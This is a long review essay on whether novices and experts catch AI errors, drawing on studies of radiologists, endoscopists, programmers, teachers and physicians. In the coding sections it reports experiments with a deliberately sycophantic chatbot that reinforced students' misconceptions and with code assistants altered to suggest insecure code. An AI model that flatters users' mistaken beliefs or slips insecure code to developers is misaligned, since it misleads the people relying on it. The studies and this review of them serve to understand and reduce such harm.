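*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) had more participants, with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-ray images and are often the first to see them. Each participant judged whether images of a patient's arm or hand showed anything abnormal, in three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21.

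They judged each image first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Finally, they saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination and its stated confidence. The AI had done well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence.

When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% before any feedback to 49.4% after all of it. The qualified radiographers' accuracy fell 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, both groups improved by similar amounts, the students by 13.0 points and the radiographers by 14.7.

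The students' accuracy fell by more than twice as much as the radiographers', but this comparison rests on only 53 student decisions and 39 radiographer decisions made after the AI gave a wrong verdict. The percentages above are averages across examinations. If all the decisions are pooled instead, the students lost about 6 points and the radiographers about 4, which is hardly a difference. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. Some of the change may also have come from seeing more views, because the first judgements were about single images and the last were about whole examinations.

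Students reported that the AI's verdict had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. This statistically significant difference is better evidence, but changing one's mind is a fault only when the new answer is worse.

The figures also show how misleading results can be without an unaided arm. After seeing the AI's verdict, the radiographers were right 65.2% of the time when it was correct and 64.3% of the time when it was wrong. These similar rates hide the harm from the AI's mistakes, because the radiographers had found the examinations on which the AI failed much easier when reading unaided. In the mammography experiment, the bias could run the other way and exaggerate the harm.

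### Experts who turned down good advice

A reviewer can reject wrong suggestions because she recognises the errors or because she tends to reject suggestions in general. To tell which, we also need to know how she responds to correct suggestions. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied responses to both correct and wrong suggestions among specialists who examine the gullet through a camera. The specialists were assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous.

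Four experts and 18 non-experts watched 96 videos, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The non-experts were hardly beginners, since they had ten years of clinical practice on average and the experts had fifteen. The researchers then sorted 1,034 decisions by whether the specialist had been right without the AI, whether the AI was right, and whether the specialist ended up right with its help. Their counts give these shares:

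| What the specialist did with the AI's help | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |
| Corrected a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |

The top row is closest to this section's question, and it shows no advantage for the experts. When the AI was wrong, both groups gave up a correct diagnosis a little over a quarter of the time. This is evidence against a large protective effect of experience in this task, even though experts made only 18 such decisions.

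Roser and colleagues emphasise the result in the other two rows. When the AI was right, 5 of the 21 changes that experts made to their diagnoses were for the worse, compared with 6 of 76 among non-experts. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it would not have been if one of those five expert decisions had gone the other way. It is also odd to drop a correct diagnosis that the AI supports. The researchers suggest that the experts were showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, though some may simply have judged a difficult video differently the second time. In interviews, specialists who had ignored the AI often gave no reason beyond feeling that its answer was wrong.

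The experts' larger problem was keeping wrong diagnoses when the AI offered the right one. Working alone, the experts were right in 71% of these decisions and the non-experts in 68%. With the AI, the experts were right in 74% and the non-experts in 75%, so the experts no longer did better. The AI alone was right in 85%, more than either group using it.

These experts neither caught more of the AI's errors nor made good use of its correct answers. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, by contrast, did as well as the other radiologists when the AI was right and much better when it was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that reviewers can't catch errors they would have made themselves, and the AI for Barrett's oesophagus tended to fail on videos that people also found hard. In more than half of the cases where it was wrong, the specialists, including the experts,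 had been wrong before they saw its answer.

### The Nature Medicine study

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2024), by far the largest study, found no effect of experience. It analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each of 15 possible findings, the radiologists gave a probability between 0 and 100, sometimes after seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers measured how far each probability was from the reference answer, and whether the AI's help brought it closer.

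The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, but years of experience did not predict which. Radiologists with up to six years of experience, the median, gained about as much as those with more. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before made a significant difference.

Skill at reading X-rays unaided did not predict how much radiologists benefited from AI either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain most when skill and benefit were measured on the same cases, but a radiologist who happens to read a case badly without AI will probably do better on it next time, with or without help. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, the pattern disappeared. Studies that report large gains for the weakest readers may contain the same error if they don't use separate sets of patients.

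This result can be consistent with the mammography experiment because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicts the average effect of AI help, and their AI was usually close to right. Its estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer for 176,130 of the judgements they analysed, which include those made without its help, and more than 80 points off for only 371. In those cases, seeing the estimate increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points. Even if experienced radiologists had resisted these bad estimates far better than junior ones, the difference would hardly have shown in an average across all the judgements.

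The participants were also all radiologists, and half had more than six years of experience. The study is good evidence that years of experience do not reliably predict which qualified radiologists will work well with AI. It is much weaker evidence about people who have been reading scans for five months or who never learned to.

Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were also more accurate with it, both on the 15 findings taken together and on most of them separately. So an employer who wants reliable reviewers would learn more from testing people without the AI than from counting their years of experience.

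### The same people gain and lose the most

Reviews of the wider literature mostly find that beginners benefit at least as much from medical AI as their seniors, and often more. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, cites a meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues in which clinicians at every level of experience benefited and the least experienced benefited most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, grouped readers by experience in 13 studies and found the same pattern in several. In one, 18 readers looked for lung nodules, and with AI those with under five years of experience found about as many as those with ten or more. But many of the experience groups in these studies had only one person. An older review, *The Added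 Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, found mixed results for chest imaging, with the most experienced physicians gaining most in some studies.

None of this conflicts with the finding that juniors are easily misled. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, draws on the mammography experiment and a Taiwanese one to argue that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts but can also be harmed most by incorrect ones. Its own results complicate the point a little, because emergency specialists also improved a great deal on subtle cases with the AI's help.

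People who readily change their minds benefit from advice that is usually better than their own judgement, but are misled when it is wrong. In the Barrett's study, the non-experts' changes of mind corrected 74 diagnoses and made 21 correct ones wrong. With a less accurate AI, the same readiness to change would have caused more errors than it fixed. So a hospital's juniors could become more accurate overall after it introduced an AI system, while missing nearly all of the system's mistakes.

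Readiness to change their answers doesn't fully explain juniors' errors, because they can also be worse at taking correct advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and primary-care physicians diagnosed middle-ear infections with a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time. The medical students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. The most experienced physicians used the advice best and reached the highest accuracy.

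The students seem to have lacked the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Their pattern of answers is hard to explain by too much trust in the AI, since they would then have accepted its correct answers too. Warning them to be more sceptical might have helped them avoid some of the AI's mistakes, but it would probably also have led them to reject more of its correct diagnoses.

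## Do novices miss errors in AI-written code, text and legal work?

In most of the medical experiments, the AI chose an answer from a short list, and clinicians could compare it with their own. Reviewers can't check generated code or text this way. Two good programmers will write the same function differently, so a difference between the AI's version and the reviewer's doesn't mean that either is wrong. An error can be on any line, in how two correct lines work together, or in something the AI left out. Reviewers also don't know how many errors there are, so after finding one they can't tell whether any remain.

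Unlike a radiologist looking at a mark on a scan, code reviewers can run the program to see what it does and ask the AI to explain it. Novices did one or both in several studies, but those studies included no experts for comparison. Such studies can show that beginners miss errors, but not that training would have helped, because trained people might have missed the same ones.

### Reading code that does the wrong thing

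*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. The students read a description of what a short function should do and predicted the correct output for three inputs. Then they read a version written by an AI model, Code Llama, and predicted what that code would produce. Half of the versions were faulty, and the researchers reminded the students that the code might contain bugs.

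One function was supposed to spell each word in a list backwards and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words, sorted them and reversed them again, so it would return "dog" and "cat". Every line is valid, and the comments accurately describe each step. A reader has to follow the words through all three steps to see this small structural error.

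The students got all three predictions right for 95 of 160 descriptions, but for only 52 of the 160 pieces of code. They did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code. Twenty-nine of the 32 students gave the intended output at least once when the code would have produced something else. Only three said they had assumed the code worked.

Zi and colleagues suggest automation bias as the reason. Lack of knowledge must also have played a part, since 18 students came across Python features they didn't know. Being more suspicious of AI code would hardly have helped one student, who had never written a function that calls itself, took this for a mistake and predicted only errors.

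The 32.5% success rate measures how often students worked out the code's output, not how often they detected errors. Sixteen students reported seeing that some code was wrong without being able to work out its output, and a reviewer could have rejected the code on that basis. The study's design also explains part of the difference in success rates between correct and faulty code. A student who ignored the code and repeated the answer from the first part could be right about correct code but would usually be wrong about faulty code.

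### A chatbot that agreed with its users

Novices who can't judge a piece of work may ask an AI system about it. But chatbots tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured how this tendency, known as sycophancy, affects novices looking for errors.

The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, most of them from an introductory course. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two short programs, one that learned to predict people's incomes and one that learned to predict the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program. In the income program, for example, one group outnumbered the other ten to one in the data, and the code didn't correct for this. Such a program runs without error messages but classifies people badly.

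The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong. They then worked on one program with a chatbot that supported their mistaken beliefs and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, and the researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program. They scored each repaired program by its F1, which is higher when the program finds more of the right cases and includes fewer wrong ones.

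With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3% of the improvement that fixing all the errors would have brought. With the agreeing chatbot, they achieved 4.8%, which was not significantly different from zero. Individual results varied widely with both chatbots.

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Twelve of them saw no difference, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but felt they had improved the program more with the one that corrected them. Some blamed their own questions for the worse session. One student who had spent several turns on irrelevant code said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

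These students had to judge AI advice, and much of the bad advice repeated their own misconceptions. This is a particular problem for novices because they have more misconceptions for a chatbot to repeat, and advice that matches what they already believe won't look wrong to them. If they ask a sycophantic chatbot to check their judgement, it may just repeat that judgement more confidently.

In ordinary use the difference would probably be smaller. Another model with access to the solutions gave both chatbots a description of what the student had misunderstood, so the correcting one had more information than an ordinary assistant would. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories. In pilot sessions, when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", the two chatbots behaved alike. Novices can therefore avoid some of the risk by asking what is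 wrong without first suggesting an answer. Since nobody worked without a chatbot, we can't tell whether the agreeing one did harm or merely failed to help.

The experiment included no experts. Among the students, familiarity with machine learning did not predict who noticed the sycophancy, but they were all near the beginning of their training. The sycophantic chatbot did less harm to frequent chatbot users on one measure, the accuracy of their beliefs about the program. Experience with the tool may therefore offer some protection even to people who know little about the subject.

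### Programs that work and students who don't understand them

Running a program can also give novices false confidence. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather, Reeves and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 21 students in an introductory course while they wrote a program to decide whether a list contained more positive or negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Twenty of them finished a working program within 35 minutes.

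Some of the 21 students already knew roughly what they wanted to write, used the AI to write it faster and ignored bad suggestions. Others struggled but thought they had done better than they had, which Prather and colleagues call an "illusion of competence". Ten students showed at least one of the difficulties the researchers were looking for, such as misunderstanding the problem or rushing to a solution. It would have been hard to tell from the finished programs alone which students had these difficulties.

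Their professor had used both tools in class from the first day and had often discussed the tools' wrong answers. Some students still overestimated themselves, but without a comparison class we can't say whether this teaching helped. Students with lower grades had more of the difficulties that the AI tools introduced (correlation about −0.5). This fits the idea that knowledge helps people handle AI suggestions, but grades also reflect effort and confidence, and 21 students is a very small sample.

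Students further along in their training can have similar trouble. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) examines the chat logs of third-year engineering students who had 30 minutes in a lab exam to find the fault in a real electronic circuit. The chatbots often gave sensible suggestions, but they were overconfident and reasoned poorly about images of the circuits. They couldn't take measurements, so their advice depended on what the students chose to measure and report. Hu and Ash found gaps in the students' grasp of fundamental concepts and in their critical thinking. The study is observational and has no expert group, and the students chose whether to use a chatbot.

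### Comparing developers with more and less experience

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 30 professional developers, 12 of whom worked in cybersecurity, did three programming tasks. Ten had an AI tool that wrote whole pieces of code on request, ten had one that completed the code they were typing, and ten had no tool. The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code, and the security specialists received the same bad suggestions as the other developers.

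Each developer could introduce an insecure suggestion at four points: two in an encryption task, one in a database query and one in a program that looked up internet addresses. The results for individual developers add up as follows:

| Insecure suggestions that ended up in the code | Security specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that wrote whole pieces of code | 11 of 16 | 22 of 24 |
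| Tool that completed code | 9 of 16 | 4 of 24 |

The specialists did somewhat better than the other developers with the first tool and much worse with the second. Neither result is strong evidence, because only four specialists and six other developers used each tool. Careful review also explains little of the other developers' low count with the second tool, because many developers who used it copied code from websites. When they pasted in a complete piece, the tool made no suggestion for them to reject.

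When asked afterwards, most of the specialists already knew about the security problems the tasks raised, although most were unfamiliar with secure ways of using encryption. They said they had little time and had concentrated on making the program work. So at least some of them had relevant knowledge and did not apply it. More years of experience did not measurably help, and developers with less than four years seemed to do slightly better than the rest. But these were working professionals, so the comparison doesn't show how someone without training would have done.

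Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote an insecure database query, the same number as with the tool that wrote whole pieces of code. On that task, the tool seems to have suggested a mistake that most of them would have made themselves, much as the AI for Barrett's oesophagus often failed where doctors did. But only one of the nine who finished the encryption task without a tool chose an insecure encryption mode, compared with eight of the ten who had the code-writing tool. Those without a tool had mostly followed examples or official documentation they found online, which probably protected them more than their own knowledge did.

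A larger study gives more support to the idea that experience matters. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 developers to build a small web application with user accounts. Some used the free version of Google's Gemini, some the paid version and some no AI. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Neither access to Gemini nor previous experience in security made a significant difference.

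But Jost and colleagues scored the finished code and did not count the AI errors that people caught. Experienced developers may have asked Gemini for better code, or written the sensitive parts themselves, without being any better at reviewing. Jost and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 students and professionals, in which people with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the AI's output. That result suggests security experience helps, unlike the experiment with the altered tools, where security specialists had no clear advantage.

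In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) more directly address premise 3, that people acquire the necessary knowledge by working unaided. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them do security-related coding tasks with an AI assistant. Some had learned the job before AI tools were common, some had adopted the tools in mid-career, and some had used them throughout their working lives. Which group an engineer belonged to did not reliably predict how well they handled security. One developer with about a year and a half of experience caught a flaw that more senior participants missed.

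This counts against a simple version of the worry that everyone who started work after AI tools arrived is a worse reviewer. But with 15 people in three groups, the study could have missed even a large difference. The youngest group had also used AI throughout their careers, but not necessarily throughout their education. Some may have learned to program at university before the tools were any good, which would have given them some foundational training.

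Experienced developers spend longer looking at code when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, to review four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but labels attributed some parts to an AI tool. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at complex passages labelled as AI-generated, though the length of their eye movements suggested that they were no more thorough.

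The researchers planted faults in the files but chose not to measure how many the reviewers found, and told the reviewers this in advance. It is therefore unclear whether the extra time led to more detections, though Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

### Translations and legal drafts

All these participants worked on programs or circuits. None of the studies measured how often translation students catch errors in machine translation or how often junior lawyers catch them in AI drafts, and none compared either group with experienced colleagues. Applying the results to text is an inference, and it is easier to defend for some errors than for others.

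Suppose an AI drafts a supply contract. One clause limits the supplier's liability to the price of the goods, another makes the supplier cover all the buyer's losses, and the contract doesn't specify which clause prevails. Both clauses are common, so a junior lawyer may recognise each one and approve the draft. To find the conflict, the reviewer has to consider what the supplier would owe if a delivery failed. By contrast, a reviewer can catch an invented court case, like those that have appeared in real court filings, just by looking it up.

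Legal review is harder for novices than code review because lawyers can't run a contract to see whether it works. At least some faults in code show up immediately, while a bad clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. But junior lawyers have years of legal education, so students with one programming course are a poor proxy for them.

Whether a reviewer catches a translation error depends a lot on whether they can read the original. The German word "eventuell" means "possibly". If an AI translates it as "eventually", a supplier who might replace a broken part seems to promise that he will. The English sentence reads well, so someone who knows only English has no reason to question it. A translation student can compare it with the German and may catch the error as easily as a professional. For mistakes like this one, knowing both languages probably matters most, and further training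 may add little. A badly chosen legal term would be a better test of the difference between students and professionals.

### Do structural errors widen the gap?

If novices mainly lack knowledge of the work, they should be almost as good as experts at catching errors that anyone can look up, but much worse at catching structural ones. None of these studies can test this, because none reports novices' and experts' detection rates separately for each kind of error.

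There is evidence that structural errors are harder for novices to find. In Beege and colleagues' experiment, beginners found syntax errors but not logic errors. But experienced people also find some errors harder than others. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers who used AI to write code. The respondents considered syntax errors the easiest to find and fix. They had more trouble diagnosing code in which the AI had misunderstood the request, made an unconfirmed assumption or forgotten an unusual case. The survey recorded opinions about difficulty and did not count the errors that respondents had missed.

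If structural errors are harder for everyone, experts need not have a bigger lead over novices on structural errors than on syntax errors. Suppose novices catch 70% of syntax errors and 20% of structural ones. If experts catch 90% and 40%, they lead by 20 points on both. If experts instead catch 80% of structural errors, they lead by 60 points on those, which is closer to what the argument predicts. The beginners' results fit either case.

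The security studies show that experience may not be enough to catch one kind of structural error, the absence of a protection that nobody requested. None of the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues observed mentioned security in their first request to the AI, not even those who had just described the relevant danger in an interview. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, 14 of the 32 reviewers used the request shown with the code as a guide to what the code should do. Even a novice can make this sensible check, and it can reveal that the AI misunderstood the request. But it won't reveal a missing protection that the request didn't mention either. The reviewer has to think of that protection independently, and knowing about the danger may not be enough, since some engineers described it and still left it out of their requests.

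## Why do experts miss AI errors too?

Some reviewers miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. Others, like most of the security specialists in Oh and colleagues' experiment, have the knowledge but don't use it. More foundational training should help the first group but may do little for the second. Novices can also fail to use what they know, so training may not help them catch every error they now miss.

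Experiments can separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. Researchers can give reviewers all the knowledge they need, and if the reviewers still miss the error, ignorance can't be the cause. Researchers can also pay people for right answers without teaching them anything. If those people then catch more errors, they must already have known enough to catch the additional ones.

### A wrong mark beside the right answers

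Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, took the first approach with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the exercise deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so it deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient.

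The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. The teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. They had registered this plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap when "a colleague" gave the mark | Average gap when "an AI" gave it |
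|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues report a gap 22% larger under the AI label, based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. So the teachers were more willing to leave a student's mark too low when they thought an AI had given it. For lenient marks, the difference was not statistically significant.

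The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even when teachers believed a colleague had given the mark, and had the right answers in front of them, they ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark in one case and 1.9 in the other. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. People tend to stay close to the first number they see, whoever suggested it, and that probably matters more here than anything specific to AI.

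Some of the gap may not be error, though. Several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they mark, so they may have knowingly given a struggling student an extra point. This doesn't undermine the comparison between labels, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but the overall gap is too rough to use as a rate of missed errors.

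The label's effect did not differ significantly with years of teaching. It was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though some of these groups' estimates overlap with their colleagues'. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. That is plausible, but half the teachers finished the survey in about seven minutes, and no real student's grade depended on it.

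Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the harsh AI because its harshness made it look competent, and they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability, based on a statistical analysis. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the main result. They asked teachers about the marker's ability only after the teachers had given their own marks, and they also report that teachers rated human markers as more able than the AI in both cases.

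### Doctors who had been taught to check

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

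Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The unaltered-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, although this was optional.

The planted errors often did not mislead the physicians. If those given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases where their advice was sound, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. They would still have put a wrong diagnosis first in more than a third of those cases.

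Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group that worked without AI. In three cases, the physicians given flawed advice also weren't given the correct answer that their colleagues received, so a doctor who didn't know the diagnosis would have lost points even without being misled.

Comparing experts' performance with and without AI advice avoids this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline. If professionals do worse with bad advice than without it, the advice must have overridden some knowledge, or at least a better guess.

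A later trial supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and scored 7.6 points higher. A red light doesn't give the right diagnosis, so if the extra points came from the cases with errors, some of these physicians could work out a better answer once they had a reason to doubt ChatGPT's.

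### When experience seems to confirm the error

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice over time that an AI system is unreliable when they can see what happens to their patients. The study involved 105 physicians and an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, and decided whether to give a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

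The classification of some patients as "highly sensitive" was meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, an effectiveness of 50 out of 100 on the researchers' scale. But the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

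The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the others. The label would therefore seem right, although the difference arose because the physicians treated more of the first group. To detect the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients were untreated. Physicians who trusted the label more left fewer of these patients untreated, so they had less evidence against it.

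In an earlier version of the experiment, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training gave no obvious protection, though the two groups were tested in separate experiments. The physicians also couldn't rely on medical knowledge, because the disease, the drug and the patients were all made up. They needed to know how to design a fair comparison, and a statistician with no medical training might have done better. The researchers also didn't test labels attributed to a human for comparison, so the result may apply to any official-looking classification.

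### Cognitive surrender

Some errors are so easy to check that almost every adult knows enough to do it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Psychologists use a set of such puzzles, the Cognitive Reflection Test, to see whether people question the first answer that comes to mind.

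Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted this test for three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which hidden instructions made answer correctly or incorrectly at random. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both their intuition and their deliberate reasoning.

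Across the experiments, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland of Ars Technica. The participants were not specialists, but these puzzles require little more than school arithmetic, so most people who accepted a wrong answer could have checked it in under a minute.

The term "surrender" may overstate what happened in some of these cases. The puzzles are designed to draw wrong answers from people even without AI, and a person who was about to say "10 cents" gives up no reasoning by accepting that answer from an AI. The acceptance rate therefore includes both people the AI misled and people who would have made the same mistake without it.

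In one experiment, the rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42% when they had an incentive to answer correctly, PsyPost reports. An incentive doesn't teach arithmetic, so the additional rejections came largely from knowledge people already had. They still failed to reject more than half of the faulty advice, either because they couldn't solve the puzzles or because the reward was too small to make them try. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were a "clean demonstration" of the phenomenon, not a complete account of how people use AI.

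When an expert catches an error that a novice accepts, the expert may know more, but may also care more about the result or expect to be blamed for it. Few experiments that compare the two groups control for motivation. The incentive result suggests that some novices could catch more errors if they were more motivated, even without learning anything new, at least when the check is as simple as adding two prices.

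### Scientists and their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers, which they know as well as anyone. The researchers first worked with three experts to sort the errors in 68 answers into 20 types. They then watched ten other scientists review answers with and without this list.

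The ten scientists readily found statements that were wrong or incomplete. The list seemed to help them notice problems they had missed, particularly subtle hallucinations and faulty citations. The researchers did not plant a known number of errors, so they could not measure what share the scientists caught. The ten may also have been unusually careful, since they had agreed to discuss their reviewing at length.

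Oddly, the errors they missed included invented citations, which a layperson can catch with a record check. One guess is that experts do fewer record checks because they rely on knowledge checks, which are quick and usually work. An author who reads an accurate summary of her own findings has little reason to look up the reference at the end.

Expertise still helped with other errors. One answer was about the early testing of a set of microphones. An AI developer working with the researchers noticed that the answer left out important information. An expert on the equipment noticed this too, and also saw that the answer misrepresented the sequence of tests.

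### What might weaken an expert's attention

People often blame fluent writing. AI systems write their mistakes as fluently as everything else, so the mistakes don't invite the scrutiny that a badly written memo would. Fluency is also a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a small study of replies to patients' messages, in which an older model, GPT-3.5, scored higher than doctors for readability and empathy, but its accuracy scores did not differ significantly from theirs.

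Fluent text may make experts miss more errors, but this is less certain. Sánchez calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies in his review tested directly. NEJM Clinician says the Pakistani trial is about a "fluency trap", but both groups in the trial received fluent text, so the difference in their scores shows the effect of wrong content rather than fluency.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. These were the largest changes in either direction. The result doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because explanations also give people reasons, but it shows that a convincing rationale can do harm.

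Physicians in the same research were not swayed when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, and their resistance increased with clinical experience. This is good evidence for premise 2, that finding errors takes knowledge of the work, and it conflicts with the idea that fluent text fools everyone equally. It also contrasts with the Pakistani trial, where trained doctors did worse with flawed advice. The two studies used different tasks and errors, and doctors may resist bad advice only when they are sure of the answer. In the mammography experiment, advice that consisted only of a category, with no fluent text, misled very experienced radiologists.

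Experts may also miss errors because their attention fades when errors are rare. Bainbridge cited older vigilance research suggesting that even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Reading a contract is more engaging than watching a dial, so the limit may not apply to such work. The experiments with experts in this section can't settle the question, because none varied how often the AI was wrong. In both trials of AI-trained physicians, half the cases contained errors, whereas a reviewer at work might see one serious error in a hundred outputs.

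*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) comes closer to measuring the process. In its online fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A long run of correct answers might have the same effect, though the experiment didn't test this.

Reviewers sometimes have good reason to put in less effort. Suppose a full check takes ten minutes. If half the outputs are faulty, a reviewer spends about 20 minutes for every faulty output checked. If one in a hundred is faulty, the same care takes more than 16 hours for each one. An expert who skims in the second case may be using her time sensibly, but she will let some errors through. An employer who expects her to catch them all is then wrong about what her review provides.

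Time pressure makes skimming more likely, but the physicians' trial didn't measure its effect, since everyone had the same 75 minutes. The trial's registry entry on MedPath lists time constraints, fatigue during long shifts and financial incentives as factors that can worsen automation bias, but these are part of the trial's rationale, not its results. The medical-education review reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which could be because they lack time, knowledge or both.

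*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in early hospital trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. The amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors clinicians catch. Frequent editing suggests that they read what they sign, but they can shorten a draft and soften its tone without noticing that it recommends the wrong dose.

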